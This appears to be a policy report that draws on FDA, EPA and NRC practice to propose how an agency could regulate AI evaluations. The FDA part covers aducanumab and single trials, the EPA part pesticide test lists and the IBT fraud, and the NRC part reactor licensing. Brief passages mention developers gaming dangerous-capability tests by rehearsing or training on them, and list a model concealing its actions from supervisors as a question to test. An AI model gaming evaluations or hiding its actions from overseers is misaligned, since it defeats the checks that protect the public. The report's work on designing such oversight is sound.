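Biogen tested aducanumab, an antibody that clears a protein called amyloid from the brain, in two identical Phase III trials of about 1,640 people each with early Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 it stopped both because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. But later data from one trial showed that patients on the high dose declined 22 per cent more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, high-dose patients did slightly worse than the placebo group.

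Biogen argued that too few patients in the failed trial had received the full dose for long enough. That may be true, but the company came up with the explanation after seeing the results. An ineffective drug has about a 5 per cent chance of passing at least one of two trials, roughly 80 times its chance of passing both.

The FDA's own reviewers disagreed. The head of its neuroscience office supported the drug, while its statistician concluded that the evidence as a whole did not show that the high dose worked. In November 2020 the agency asked its outside committee whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence of effectiveness. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

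The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021. It used accelerated approval, which lets a company rely on a surrogate, a laboratory measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The FDA accepted the reduction in amyloid as the surrogate, although its officials had told the committee they were not using amyloid that way. Three committee members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard. He had earlier warned in RAPS's *Almost half of all new drug approvals in 2018* about single trials that depend on "unvalidated surrogate measures".

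About four in ten high-dose patients had swelling or small bleeds in the brain, mostly without symptoms. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, largely limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. A congressional investigation in 2022 counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen over a year and called the approval process "rife with irregularities". Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024 before finishing the trial meant to confirm its benefit. Two later antibodies that clear amyloid modestly slowed decline in their trials, so the FDA's decision to rely on amyloid may have been sounder than its critics allowed.

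The statistician caught the weak evidence and described the problem in writing. The outside experts agreed, but the officials who made the decision overruled them. Outsiders could see this because the FDA published the separate reviews and held the committee meeting in public. If an agency regulating AI issued only a single agreed opinion, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had missed a bad test or noticed the problem and accepted the test anyway.

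### One trial by default

The two-trial rule had been weakening for years. In 1997 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a drug on one adequate trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as results in a related disease. *Study tracks sharp drop in FDA approvals based on 2 pivotal trials* (Taylor, 2020) reports that the share of approvals with two or more main trials fell by almost 30 percentage points over two decades. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017 the most common number of studies supporting a new drug was one.

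Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, announced in December 2025 that one trial would become the default for drug approval (Eglovitch 2025, *This Week at FDA*). Prasad and Makary (2026) gave the reasons in February in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. They argue that two trials made sense when companies were testing substances with little biological rationale, but that a second trial now often isn't worth its cost of $30 million to $150 million. They also expect reviewers to examine one trial more carefully than they would examine two.

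The first of these arguments is consistent with the arithmetic if the biology really does predict which drugs work. Prasad and Makary cite the leukaemia drug imatinib, which the FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts and which later visibly reduced national death rates. Aducanumab also had the biological effect its designers intended, but its benefit to patients is still in doubt. The FDA would not necessarily have approved it under the new policy, since Prasad and Makary say that the agency may want more studies when a drug affects only a surrogate.

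Critics objected more to the way the FDA made the change than to the change itself. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) quotes Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, complaining that "two guys wrote a two-page editorial". Robert Califf, a former commissioner, thought the approach reasonable but wanted far more detail. Makary resigned in May, and Turow thought the FDA might go back to asking for two trials in most cases.

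Instead, the agency put the policy into its draft guidance of June 2026. A company that relies on one trial now needs either an unusually persuasive trial or strong confirmatory evidence, normally from related trials, and should discuss its approach with the FDA before the trial starts. The FDA may accept a threshold looser than 2.5 per cent for some serious diseases and may want a stricter one when there is little reason to expect success. It can still recommend a second trial, for example when the first trial excluded age groups that will use the drug.

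Companies used to have to persuade the FDA that one trial was enough. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second. The draft is not binding, and the agency's leadership was changing again in December, but *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, a Clinical Supply Leader column published that month, still treated one trial as the standard. All of this happened under wording that Congress adopted in 1997. An AI law that required only "adequate" testing would leave its agency just as free to change how much testing it asks for.

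### What the FDA's record shows

In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues, then at the FDA, compared 61 complete response letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases about them. Nearly half of the letters cited problems with both safety and effectiveness, and only 13 per cent cited neither, so reviewers were finding more than paperwork errors. In 32 letters, the FDA asked for a new clinical trial. The companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and overall they disclosed only 14 per cent of the FDA's statements. Seven letters reported more deaths among patients taking the drug, and only one company mentioned this publicly. These findings are a reason to doubt that AI developers would publicise criticism of their own tests.

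Leonard Sacks and colleagues, also at the FDA, studied all 302 applications for drugs with new active ingredients from 2000 to 2012. The agency approved half of them the first time. Of the 151 it turned down, 71 later won approval, after a median delay of 435 days. Problems with effectiveness affected 76 per cent of the drugs that never won approval, compared with 39 per cent of those approved later.

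The FDA began publishing complete response letters in bulk in July 2025. The first batch contained more than 200 letters from 2020 to 2024, all about drugs that the agency later approved, so it over-represents faults that companies can fix, such as problems at a factory. In September the FDA added 89 letters about withdrawn or pending applications and promised to release new letters promptly. The new letters will make a better sample as they accumulate.

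This evidence doesn't show how much harm the refusals prevented. A letter lists what reviewers thought was wrong, but because the drug stayed off the market, nobody can count the patients it would have injured or helped. There are also no letters for drugs that companies abandoned because they expected a refusal.

In 2017, Nicholas Downing and colleagues looked at the opposite error. They followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, for a median of almost 12 years. New safety problems emerged for 71 of them, or 32 per cent. These drugs had 123 such problems in all: 3 withdrawals, 61 new or stronger boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a label) and 59 other safety announcements. The first problem usually came about four years after approval. Drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline had nearly twice the rate of later problems, perhaps because reviewers rushed or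 because harder cases take longer.

A third is not necessarily a high failure rate, because many of these problems were too rare for any normal trial to find. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, trials with 3,000 patients have about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one case. A new warning may also mean that monitoring after approval is working well. Downing's study has no comparison group of drugs sold without review, so it cannot show how many more problems there would have been without it.

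A more direct test would be to plant known faults in practice dossiers and count how many the reviewers find. An AI agency could do this cheaply from the start by giving its staff a set of evaluation reports, some of them from deliberately weakened tests, and checking whether they could identify those.

### Agreeing an AI evaluation plan in advance

The FDA's reviewers can catch weak tests mainly because they see the plan before the trial and the patient-level data after it. An agency that received only an AI developer's finished report would have neither. To get both, it would have to agree with the developer on each important evaluation beforehand.

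For the fifty break-in exercises from the start of this report, the developer and the agency would first write down the question, such as whether the model could get a moderately skilled criminal into a company's network. They would then set the exercises, the tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget for each attempt and the result that would count as dangerous. The dangerous result might be success on any three of the fifty exercises within a hundred attempts each.

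The plan would have to name the exact version of the model. A model that refuses to attack anything will fail every exercise, but a criminal may bypass the refusals, so the agency would probably want to test a version without them. The plan would also need a rule for runs that crash, as a drug trial needs one for patients who drop out. If the developer could count a crash as a failed break-in, broken software would make the model look safe.

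The agency would also want proof that the test can detect the ability. Testers could give the same exercises and tools to a skilled human, or to an older model known to have solved some of them. If that person or model also fails, the test may be at fault.

Other evaluations would look more like drug trials. To find out whether a model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work, testers could randomly give some novices the model and others only the internet, and have the results graded by people who don't know which group each novice was in. The plan should state the largest tolerable increase in the success rate and require enough participants to rule out a larger one. The FDA's usual rule for significance would be the wrong one here. If four of ten novices succeed with the model and two of ten succeed without it, the difference is not statistically significant, even though the model may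 have doubled the success rate.

Private rehearsals are a harder problem. A developer can try the exercises first and then propose a test plan it knows its model will pass. It could also train the model on the exercises, even by accident. The agency would need the logs of earlier runs, and it should keep some exercises secret until the day of the test.

Drug companies and the FDA can spend months on a trial plan. An AI agency would have to settle most of its plan while the model was still in training, perhaps by amending a standing agreement for each developer's series of models. Methods of elicitation, or drawing out the most a model can do, might improve before the test, so the agreement could let testers add attempts or better tools at any time but never remove them. As with a special protocol assessment, the agency could reopen the plan if a substantial new issue arose, such as a technique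 that doubled success rates, and it should have to give its reasons in writing.

Afterwards, the developer would hand over the full transcript of every attempt, which comes to 5,000 transcripts at a hundred attempts per exercise. Reviewers could sort them with software and then read a sample of the failures, looking for runs in which the model misread the instructions or ran out of budget one step from success. An agency with access to the model could also repeat any suspicious attempt with a bigger budget, whereas nobody can rerun a finished drug trial on the same patients.

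## Whether the required tests can be listed in advance: the EPA's rules for pesticides

The EPA publishes a list of the studies it expects for a pesticide, so a company with a new weedkiller can look up most of what it will have to test before it spends anything on testing. This avoids much of the staff time and uncertainty involved in agreeing a separate test plan for every product.

### How the list works

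The EPA lists its test requirements in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Data Requirements for Pesticides* (2007), usually called Part 158. It divides pesticides into 12 patterns of use, such as outdoor food crops, greenhouses, forestry and indoor use at home. Its tables cover toxicity to people, harm to wildlife, residues in food, and what happens to the chemical in soil and water. A company finds the columns that match its product, which mark each study as required, conditionally required or not required.

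The toxicology table has 27 entries. A pesticide for food crops generally needs 20 of them, and one with no food use needs 15. These tests range from putting the chemical in a rabbit's eye to feeding it to rats for two years to see whether they develop tumours. The results of cheap tests help decide which expensive ones a company must run. For example, a company has to test whether residues on leaves poison honeybees only if bees are likely to meet the chemical and a dose of less than 11 micrograms per bee killed half the bees in an earlier test.

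Part 158 covers only what to study. Separate EPA guidelines suggest methods, including how many animals to use and what to measure, but a company may choose another method that serves the same purpose. EPA scientists then evaluate each study in writing and grade it acceptable or unacceptable. They consider whether the laboratory used generally accepted methods, took enough measurements and included proper controls. The EPA will not reject a study just because the agency changed its recommended method after the study began, as long as the data still serve their purpose.

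The company also has to point out certain bad results. For a cancer study, it must sign a statement on whether tumours became more common as the dose rose. For most long-term studies, it must state whether the results imply a lower safe dose than the one the EPA currently uses. Reviewers therefore don't have to find these results themselves in thousands of pages.

### From a rat study to a limit

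The most important number in many of these studies is the highest dose at which researchers found no harm. Suppose rats stay healthy on 10 milligrams of a pesticide per kilogram of body weight a day, but develop liver damage at the next dose up. The EPA normally divides the 10 milligrams by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. Under the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, it divides by a further 10 to protect infants and children, unless reliable data show that a different factor would be safe. The limit is then 10 ÷ (10 × 10 × 10), or 0.01 milligrams per kilogram a day.

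The limit for a child who weighs 15 kilograms is therefore 0.15 milligrams a day. If apples in field trials contain 0.5 milligrams of the pesticide per kilogram, a child who eats 200 grams of apples a day takes in 0.1 milligrams. The EPA could allow this amount if other food, drinking water and use around the home added no more than 0.05 milligrams. At 1 milligram per kilogram, the apples alone would put the child over the limit.

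Dividing by 1,000 allows for differences between rats and people, but it doesn't correct for a study that used too few rats. If the 10-milligram dose makes one rat in 20 ill, a group of 20 rats has about a 36 per cent chance of showing no illness. With 50 rats, the chance falls to about 8 per cent. If a study detected the illness, the EPA might start from 3 milligrams instead of 10, which would cut the limit to 0.003 milligrams. A company can therefore get a higher limit by running a smaller study, so the EPA needs to check the number of animals as well as the result.

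A checklist of required tests would have counted a 1972 experiment on the insecticide chlorpyrifos as done, even though the study was faulty. Regulators relied on the experiment, which was carried out on people, to set safe levels of exposure, and its faults distorted those limits for years. When researchers at the University of Washington reanalysed it, they found that the original analysis had left out some of the data. According to the University of Washington's *Data omission in key EPA insecticide study shows need for review* (2020), a modern analysis would have shown that the chemical's effect built up over time and that the experiment had never found a no-effect dose. Lianne Sheppard, one of the researchers, said the EPA had approved uses that "never should have been allowed".

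### Waivers and later demands

A fixed list will include some tests that make no sense for a particular product. The EPA will waive a study if the company could not carry it out or if the results would not help. An article republished by the Lifeboat Foundation reports that the EPA granted 972 requests to waive toxicity tests between December 2011 and May 2018, or 89 per cent of those it received. It granted 97 per cent of requests to waive studies of harm to the immune system.

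A high approval rate can be consistent with careful review, because the EPA encourages companies to discuss a waiver before they apply, and they may drop the weakest requests early. But Part 158 still marks the immune study as required for nearly every pesticide. If the EPA almost always waives a study, it should take the study off the list, so that outsiders can see the change and object to it.

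The EPA can also add studies to the listed ones for an unusual product. After approval, it can issue a data call-in, which orders the company to supply further studies by a set date. If the company doesn't, the EPA may suspend the product.

The EPA asked for the right study of the weedkiller Dacthal but took more than a decade to obtain it and act on the result. In 2013 it ordered the maker, AMVAC, to supply more than 20 studies by January 2016, including one on thyroid hormones in developing animals. AMVAC submitted the thyroid study in August 2022, after the EPA had moved to suspend the product for missing data. The EPA concluded from the study that Dacthal could harm unborn babies, and in August 2024 it issued its first emergency suspension of a pesticide in almost 40 years.

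### Selling a pesticide while studies are outstanding

A conditional registration lets a company start selling a pesticide before it has supplied all the data. The EPA may grant one for a near copy of an existing pesticide or for a new use of one. It may also grant one for a new active ingredient if the agency imposed a data requirement too recently for the company to have finished the study. In that case, it must find that using the product in the meantime is in the public interest and will not cause unreasonable harm. Companies usually have one to four years to send in the missing data.

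Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined whether companies were meeting these deadlines. GAO's *Pesticides* (2013) reports that the EPA's database listed 11,205 of 16,156 registrations, or 69 per cent, as conditional. The true number was lower, but the EPA could not tell the auditors what it was. Staff had also used "conditional" for other things, such as approvals that depended on a new label, and the software didn't let them remove the term once a company had supplied its data.

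Each of the EPA's 20 product managers was responsible for about 800 registrations. They kept track of missing studies with spreadsheets, handwritten notes and memory. The makers of foramsulfuron, a weedkiller ingredient, owed the EPA two studies on plants by December 2004, but the EPA did not notice until 2012 that it had never received them. That year it also found that nobody had reviewed a study of honeybees and the insecticide acetamiprid that a company had sent in 2001. The GAO had warned in 1986 that the EPA could not track these studies.

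The EPA replied that most companies did send their data. It had checked 544 fairly recent conditional registrations and concluded that companies had completed 96 per cent of the required actions on time. The GAO could not confirm this, partly because the EPA could not find some of the documents. In 2014 the EPA published a table of new ingredients it had conditionally registered since 2000. *U.S. EPA Updated Conditional Pesticide Registration Web Page* (2014), in the trade publication AgroPages, reported that the vast majority of companies had submitted their data. Missing studies were therefore probably uncommon, but the EPA had no reliable way to notice them.

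EPA officials told the GAO that they could not recall ever cancelling a registration because of data that arrived after it was granted. Their first judgements may have been sound. But it is also harder to cancel a product that farmers already use than to refuse a new one, and a company already selling its product has little reason to hurry a study that might count against it.

### How the list ages

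When the EPA updated Part 158 in 2007, it explained in *Pesticides; Data Requirements for Conventional Chemicals* (2007) that it had been imposing some requirements case by case since 1984 without adding them to the rules. For up to 23 years, a company that read only the published list could therefore have missed some of what the agency required.

The toxicology table in force in July 2026 was still the one from 2007. The wildlife tables are also out of date. The only honeybee study they routinely require tests what happens when the chemical touches an adult bee. Since 2014, EPA guidance has also called for tests on larvae and on adults that eat the chemical over several days, but the tables still don't include those tests.

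When the list changes, products tested under the old one are still on the market. In the 1980s the GAO found that most of the 60,000 registered pesticide products had not been fully tested to the requirements of the time. In 1988 Congress passed a law to speed up their re-examination, which Ferguson and Gray describe in *1988 FIFRA Amendments* (1989). The EPA must now review every pesticide at least every 15 years.

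Adding a new type of test has taken longer still. In 1996 Congress told the EPA to screen pesticides for effects on human hormones. The EPA's Inspector General reported in *EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Has Made Limited Progress in Assessing Pesticides* (2021) that, 25 years later, the agency had still not tested all pesticides and had completed the first stage of screening for only 52 chemicals. Congress had already settled what to screen for, but the EPA still had to develop and validate the tests, order companies to run them and decide what the results meant.

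The Inspector General has since criticised how the EPA reviews evidence on cancer. According to PEER, an advocacy group for public employees, a recent follow-up report found that the agency still had no specific criteria for when outside experts must check its cancer assessments of pesticides. Part 158 specifies when a company must run a cancer study, but not how the EPA should interpret a disputed one.

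### Industrial Bio-Test

In the early 1970s many of the studies in the EPA's files came from Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, the largest private testing laboratory in the country. *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023) reports that IBT carried out about 22,000 toxicology studies, 35 to 40 per cent of all tests in American private laboratories.

Many of IBT's results were worthless. Wild rats got into the animal rooms and chewed the feet of caged ones. Staff replaced dead animals with live ones without recording it. A laboratory assistant testified that the supervisor, Paul Wright, made up body weights when there were none on file for part of a study. IBT's clients could influence its conclusions too. In 1975 IBT sent its client Monsanto a draft that described an industrial chemical as "slightly tumorigenic". Monsanto asked for "does not appear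 to be carcinogenic" instead, and IBT agreed. Rosner and Markowitz have been expert witnesses in lawsuits against Monsanto, but they base this account on company documents and sworn testimony.

EPA reviewers saw only the finished reports, which looked like competent science. The fraud began to come out in 1976, when FDA inspectors visited IBT's laboratory and found that its raw data didn't match its reports (Monsanto, *Testing fraud*, 2005). By then, IBT had tested about 200 pesticide ingredients (Hoffman, *Four indicted for falsifying safety data*). They included atrazine and 2,4-D, two of the best-known weedkillers.

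The EPA then had to work out which studies it could still trust. According to the EPA's summary of the programme, the agency checked whether the raw data supported each report and whether the study met its guidelines. If a study failed, staff searched the rest of the file for evidence to replace it. This took so long that the agency stopped doing it in 1982. From then on, companies had to replace a failed study unless they could persuade the agency that this was unnecessary.

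Counts of the invalid studies vary. GAO's *Pesticide Safety* (2014) says that investigators invalidated several hundred. The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sets a deadline for pesticide makers* reported in July 1983 that the EPA had found 801 tests on 140 chemicals to be invalid. The larger counts may include studies that nobody checked, because the EPA treated a study as invalid if the company chose not to audit it. Many of the pesticides meanwhile remained on sale. In 1983 the EPA gave the makers of 34 of them 90 days to show that their products were safe or promise to do so. Later that year a federal court convicted three former IBT officials, including Wright, of fraud.

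### Good laboratory practice

The FDA responded with rules on good laboratory practice in 1978. The EPA issued its own for toxicology studies in 1983, now 40 CFR Part 160, and extended them to nearly all pesticide research in 1989. Before a study starts, the laboratory must write a plan and put one person in charge. Staff must record data promptly. If they correct an entry, they must leave the original readable and add the reason, the date and a signature. A separate quality assurance unit checks the work and keeps a schedule of all the laboratory's studies, which makes it harder to abandon an unwelcome one unnoticed. The laboratory must also keep its raw data so that an inspector can compare them with the report years later.

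These rules would have made IBT's invented body weights much easier to catch, but only if someone checked the records. The GAO found that between 2009 and 2013 the EPA inspected 51 to 80 of about 1,400 eligible laboratories a year. At that rate, a laboratory could expect an inspection once every 17 to 27 years. Most inspections took place after the EPA had decided on the product. In the previous five years, the agency had not refused or revoked any registration because of an inspection, although it had made companies repeat studies.

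Foreign inspectors make up for some of this. In May 2024 the EPA stopped accepting studies from Palamur Biosciences, a laboratory in India, after an inspection by Indian officials raised the possibility that the laboratory had falsified data (EPA, 2024).

ENSSER, a European network of scientists critical of industry testing, rightly complains that good laboratory practice does not guarantee a study's scientific quality and does nothing about the conflict of interest, since the company still pays the laboratory. A laboratory could follow every rule while testing too few rats to detect the harm. The rules help a reviewer trust that the laboratory did what it reported, but the reviewer still has to decide whether the study was adequate.

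### What an AI list should fix

A published list of required tests would help AI developers as it helps pesticide companies. Developers could plan and budget for the tests while a model was still in training, and a small developer would not need long experience with the agency to know which tests it required. Officials would also find it harder to impose extra requirements on a company they disliked.

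But AI tests go out of date much faster than rat studies. When Epoch AI, a research organisation, launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, not safety, but a rule that used a similar test to identify the most capable models would have stopped working within 14 months, and agencies often take longer than that to write a rule.

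If a test becomes so easy that every new model exceeds the threshold, the agency has to look at all of them more closely, which wastes effort but doesn't let a dangerous model through. An outdated method can be more harmful. Suppose a rule written in 2025 let developers use that year's software tools to test whether a model can break into computer systems. A 2026 model might fail every exercise with those tools, while a criminal using the same model with better tools might succeed. The developer would have met the requirement, and the agency would have a falsely reassuring result.

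Congress could avoid much of this by copying Part 158's split between rule and guidance. The rule would list the questions a developer has to answer, and the agency would explain how to answer them in guidance it could revise every few months. Some questions would apply to every model above a certain capability and others only to some, as in this invented example.

| Question | When the developer must answer it |
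|---|---|
| Can the model get a moderately skilled criminal into a company's network? | Always |
| Can it help a novice make a biological weapon? | Written tests always; a trial with novices if the model does as well as experts on those tests |
| Can users get around its refusals? | If testing finds a dangerous ability |
| Can someone remove its refusals by retraining it? | If the developer plans to let people download the weights |
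| Will it conceal its actions from the people supervising it? | If it will work for long periods on its own |

Questions like these should last longer than any set of exercises. The rule should leave out the exercises, because the agency needs to keep some of them secret. Pesticide regulators don't have this problem, since publishing the method of a rat study doesn't change what the chemical does to rats.

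The EPA's promise not to reject a study just because its guidelines have changed would also suit AI evaluations, with the same condition attached. A developer that followed the guidance in March shouldn't have to repeat its tests because the agency preferred a different scoring system in April. But a much better method of eliciting the model's abilities would justify a new test, just as it would justify reopening an agreed test plan.

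Because new questions will also come up, the agency would need the power to add one for a particular model immediately, and a duty to review the whole list at least once a year. The EPA's experience with hormone testing suggests that Congress should also set a deadline for the agency to have a usable test and provide money to develop it. The agency should publish waivers and the reasons for them, so that a question doesn't stay on the list when almost nobody has to answer it.

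Releasing a model while some tests are unfinished would be riskier than conditionally registering a pesticide. Companies get one to four years to complete their pesticide studies, which is about as long as an AI model stays current, or longer. If an AI agency allowed early release at all, the permission should lapse after a few weeks unless the developer had delivered the results. The developer would then have a reason to finish quickly, and enforcement would not depend on a product manager with 800 files remembering the deadline. This would work only for models that stay on the developer's own servers.

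### Records for evaluators paid by developers

An outside evaluator that depends on AI developers for its income is in much the same position as IBT was. Record-keeping rules would make it harder for the evaluator to please those developers without leaving evidence, but it would still have reasons to please them.

Besides following an agreed plan, the evaluator would name the person responsible for the evaluation and have software log every run as it happened, including runs stopped early. Someone who had not worked on the evaluation would compare the final report with those records. The evaluator would also keep every draft it showed the developer and every change the developer requested. If IBT had been required to keep such drafts and requests, an inspector could have found Monsanto's rewording of the cancer result in IBT's files.

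The developer could sign a statement like the one that accompanies a pesticide study. In it, the developer would have to say whether the model had succeeded more often than the agency assumes in its current assessment, or whether any earlier run had given a worse result than the one in the report. A false answer would expose the developer to penalties even if the rest of the report was accurate.

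Inspection of AI evaluations could be much more thorough than inspection of pesticide studies. An EPA inspector has to travel to a laboratory and pick one or two studies to examine. An AI agency could receive complete records electronically, use software to check all of them for gaps, and repeat a random sample of runs itself. It would need to repeat some because a dishonest evaluator could fabricate an electronic log as easily as Wright made up the weights of rats.

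The agency should also record which evaluator and which method produced each result. If only a few organisations test the leading models, a mistake at one of them could affect several developers, as IBT's failures affected about 200 pesticide ingredients. With these records, the agency could find every affected result and, as the EPA eventually did, assume that each one needs replacing unless the developer shows otherwise. A developer could often rerun a suspect evaluation within days, while repeating a cancer study in rats takes two years.

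## Whether a new kind of design can be reviewed: the NRC and reactor licensing

The NRC judges the worst reactor accidents largely from calculations, because nobody can melt the core of a full-size reactor near a city to measure how much radioactivity escapes. With a pesticide, by contrast, a laboratory can feed it to rats and count the tumours. NRC reviewers have to decide whether the calculations are good enough, which is hardest when a design is unlike any that has run before.

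### Accidents on a computer

Reactor designers have studied loss-of-coolant accidents more than any other kind. If a large pipe breaks, the water that cools the core rushes out. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. Emergency systems have to get water back to the core before the cladding, the metal tubing around the fuel, turns brittle and shatters.

Designers simulate this with a program that divides the core and pipes into small volumes and calculates how water, steam and heat move between them. The program uses both the laws of physics and formulas fitted to experiments. To validate it, engineers build a scaled-down model of the reactor, often with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel, open a break in it and compare the measured temperatures with the program's predictions.

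The NRC's temperature limit for cladding in this accident is 2,200°F. Suppose a program predicts a peak of 1,800°F, and in tests its predictions were rarely more than 200 degrees too low. The design then has a margin of 200 degrees even after allowing for error. Without the tests, the prediction would be weak evidence that the design meets the limit, because the error might be 50 degrees or 500.

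Each such calculation covers one accident. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely different chains of failures are. If a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of operation, emergency cooling fails after one in 1,000 of those breaks, and the containment building fails in one in ten of those cases, this chain releases radioactivity once in 100 million years.

The answer can be badly wrong if failures have a common cause. Two pumps that each fail one time in 100 will fail together one time in 10,000 if their failures are independent. But if one failure in 20 has a cause that disables both, they fail together about once in 1,700. In 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the electrical cables while using a lighted candle to look for air leaks. The fire nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment, according to a short history by the NRC.

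### What the NRC asks of an unfamiliar design

The main rule on unfamiliar designs is 10 CFR 50.43(e), in the Code of Federal Regulations section *Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications*. It applies to reactors that differ significantly from the water-cooled designs licensed before 1997, or that use innovative safety features, such as cooling by gravity instead of pumps.

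The applicant must show how each safety feature performs, using analysis, tests, experience or a combination. It must also show that the features' effects on one another are acceptable, and it needs "sufficient data" to assess its analytical tools over a wide enough range of normal conditions, disturbances and accidents. Alternatively, it can test a prototype plant, which the eCFR defines as similar to the real design "in all features and size". The NRC may restrict where the prototype is built or require extra protection in case a test goes wrong.

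Because of the data requirement, a designer who submits a reassuring calculation also has to show why anyone should trust the computer program that produced it. The rule doesn't say how much data is sufficient, so the reviewers decide.

NRC reviewers work from the Standard Review Plan, a public manual that sets out what to check in each part of an application and what results to accept. The manual is guidance, so an applicant may use another method if it can justify the choice. The NRC wrote the manual for water-cooled reactors, so it helps less with a reactor cooled by molten salt.

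When reviewers find a gap, they send a request for additional information, a formal question whose answer goes on the official record. They also audit the company's underlying calculations and test records without making it file them all. The NRC wrote in the Federal Register (1988) that twenty years' experience had shown that doing its own independent calculations was the most effective way to review a company's new methods.

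The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of outside experts established by Congress, then questions the staff and the company, and writes to the commissioners. It cannot grant or refuse a licence. According to the NRC's detailed history of the 1960s, this left the committee freer than the staff to challenge accepted assumptions.

### The emergency cooling dispute

In 1966, when power companies were ordering much larger reactors, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) asked what would happen if the core of one melted. General Electric and Westinghouse had no satisfactory answer. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated reactors before the NRC, had counted on the containment building to hold any radioactive material that escaped from the reactor, but a large molten core might get through it. Safety now depended on emergency cooling, and there was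 very little test evidence that it would work.

The commissioners persuaded the ACRS to withhold a letter about this while a task force studied it. In 1967 the task force reported that existing cooling systems were reliable enough. Its chairman and some members privately thought many of the conclusions were "judgments rather than solid fact".

The AEC was building a small test reactor in Idaho, called LOFT, in which researchers would stage the accident with real nuclear fuel. They planned to start the nuclear tests in 1971, but weak management, a design change and tight budgets delayed the first one until 1978. The AEC kept licensing plants in the meantime, and government budget officials asked why it needed more safety research if those plants were safe.

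In late 1970 researchers in Idaho ran four preliminary tests on an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure held the emergency water back, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

The rig had one cooling loop, while commercial reactors had two to four, so water in a real plant would have had more routes to the core. But the accident models had not predicted the result. One scientist who worked on the tests was fairly sure that a real core could be flooded, but added that "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have".

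Tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory also cast doubt on manufacturers' claim that cladding would survive as long as the core stayed below 2,700°F. The researchers found significant embrittlement after two minutes at 2,500°F, or 35 minutes at 1,950°F.

The AEC tried to keep the results from the public, and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, but the *Washington Post* published the Idaho story in May 1971. The AEC issued interim criteria in June, before its own experts had finished studying the problem. Designers had to show by calculation that the cladding would stay below 2,300°F. They also had to assume that any emergency water injected while the reactor was still emptying, a quarter to a third of the supply, would be lost. Some plants would have to cut power by 2 to 8 per cent to comply.

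Replacing a doubtful calculation with a pessimistic assumption was a reasonable response to the Idaho tests, and lowering the power added some margin. The 2,300°F limit was harder to defend because Oak Ridge staff doubted it would prevent embrittlement in all conditions. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC, called the criteria "operationally vague and meaningless". In December 1971 the licensing board for the second reactor at Indian Point, near New York City, said it did not have enough information to grant an operating licence.

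The AEC's public hearings in 1972 and 1973 took 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019) quotes testimony from the critic Daniel Ford, who was astonished at how many people in the government's own laboratories disagreed with the AEC's official position. The final rule of December 1973 lowered the limit to 2,200°F and prescribed pessimistic assumptions for every accident model.

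The consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the group Friends of the Earth had meanwhile asked for 20 plants to shut down or cut their power. A federal appeals court declined to order this. In *Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Judge Robinson (1975) accepted the AEC's view that "reasonable assurance" does not mean certainty.

LOFT eventually supplied the missing evidence. According to *Seventies*, an online history of the period, researchers ran its first nuclear loss-of-coolant test in December 1978 and had completed 43 tests of various kinds by the end of 1982. These and other experiments showed that cladding would stay much cooler than the prescribed models calculated. In 1988 the NRC began allowing more realistic models, as long as companies also estimated the uncertainty.

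Under the 1988 rule, a company must report promptly if errors or changes in its model add up to more than 50°F, and those in opposite directions don't cancel out. For example, an error that made the result 40 degrees too high and another that made it 30 degrees too low count as 70 degrees, not 10. The NRC reasoned that large errors in either direction cast doubt on the whole model.

The reactors were apparently safer in this accident than the AEC's critics had feared, but in 1971 nobody had the evidence to show it. The board that delayed Indian Point was therefore right that the testing was insufficient, even if the plant was safe.

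Regulators had concentrated on the largest possible pipe break and paid much less attention to smaller leaks and how operators would respond to them. Such a leak led to the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when water escaped through a valve that had stuck open. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and reduced it to a trickle, and about half the core melted.

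### NuScale's two reviews

NuScale, a company in Oregon, designed a small water-cooled reactor that needs no pumps or emergency power to stay cool in an accident. The design used conventional fuel but an unconventional cooling system, so the company tested the cooling on an electrically heated rig at Oregon State University, about one-third the reactor's height. NuScale says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on its first application. It submitted about 12,000 pages at the end of 2016 and made some two million more available for audits.

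NRC staff asked well over a thousand formal questions. They finished the technical review in August 2020, about three and a half years after accepting the application. Late in the review, the ACRS pressed NuScale about boron, which is dissolved in the cooling water to help control the chain reaction. In some accidents, water would boil off and condense elsewhere, leaving its boron behind. If enough of this low-boron water flowed back into the core, the chain reaction could restart. NuScale changed the design to keep the water better mixed.

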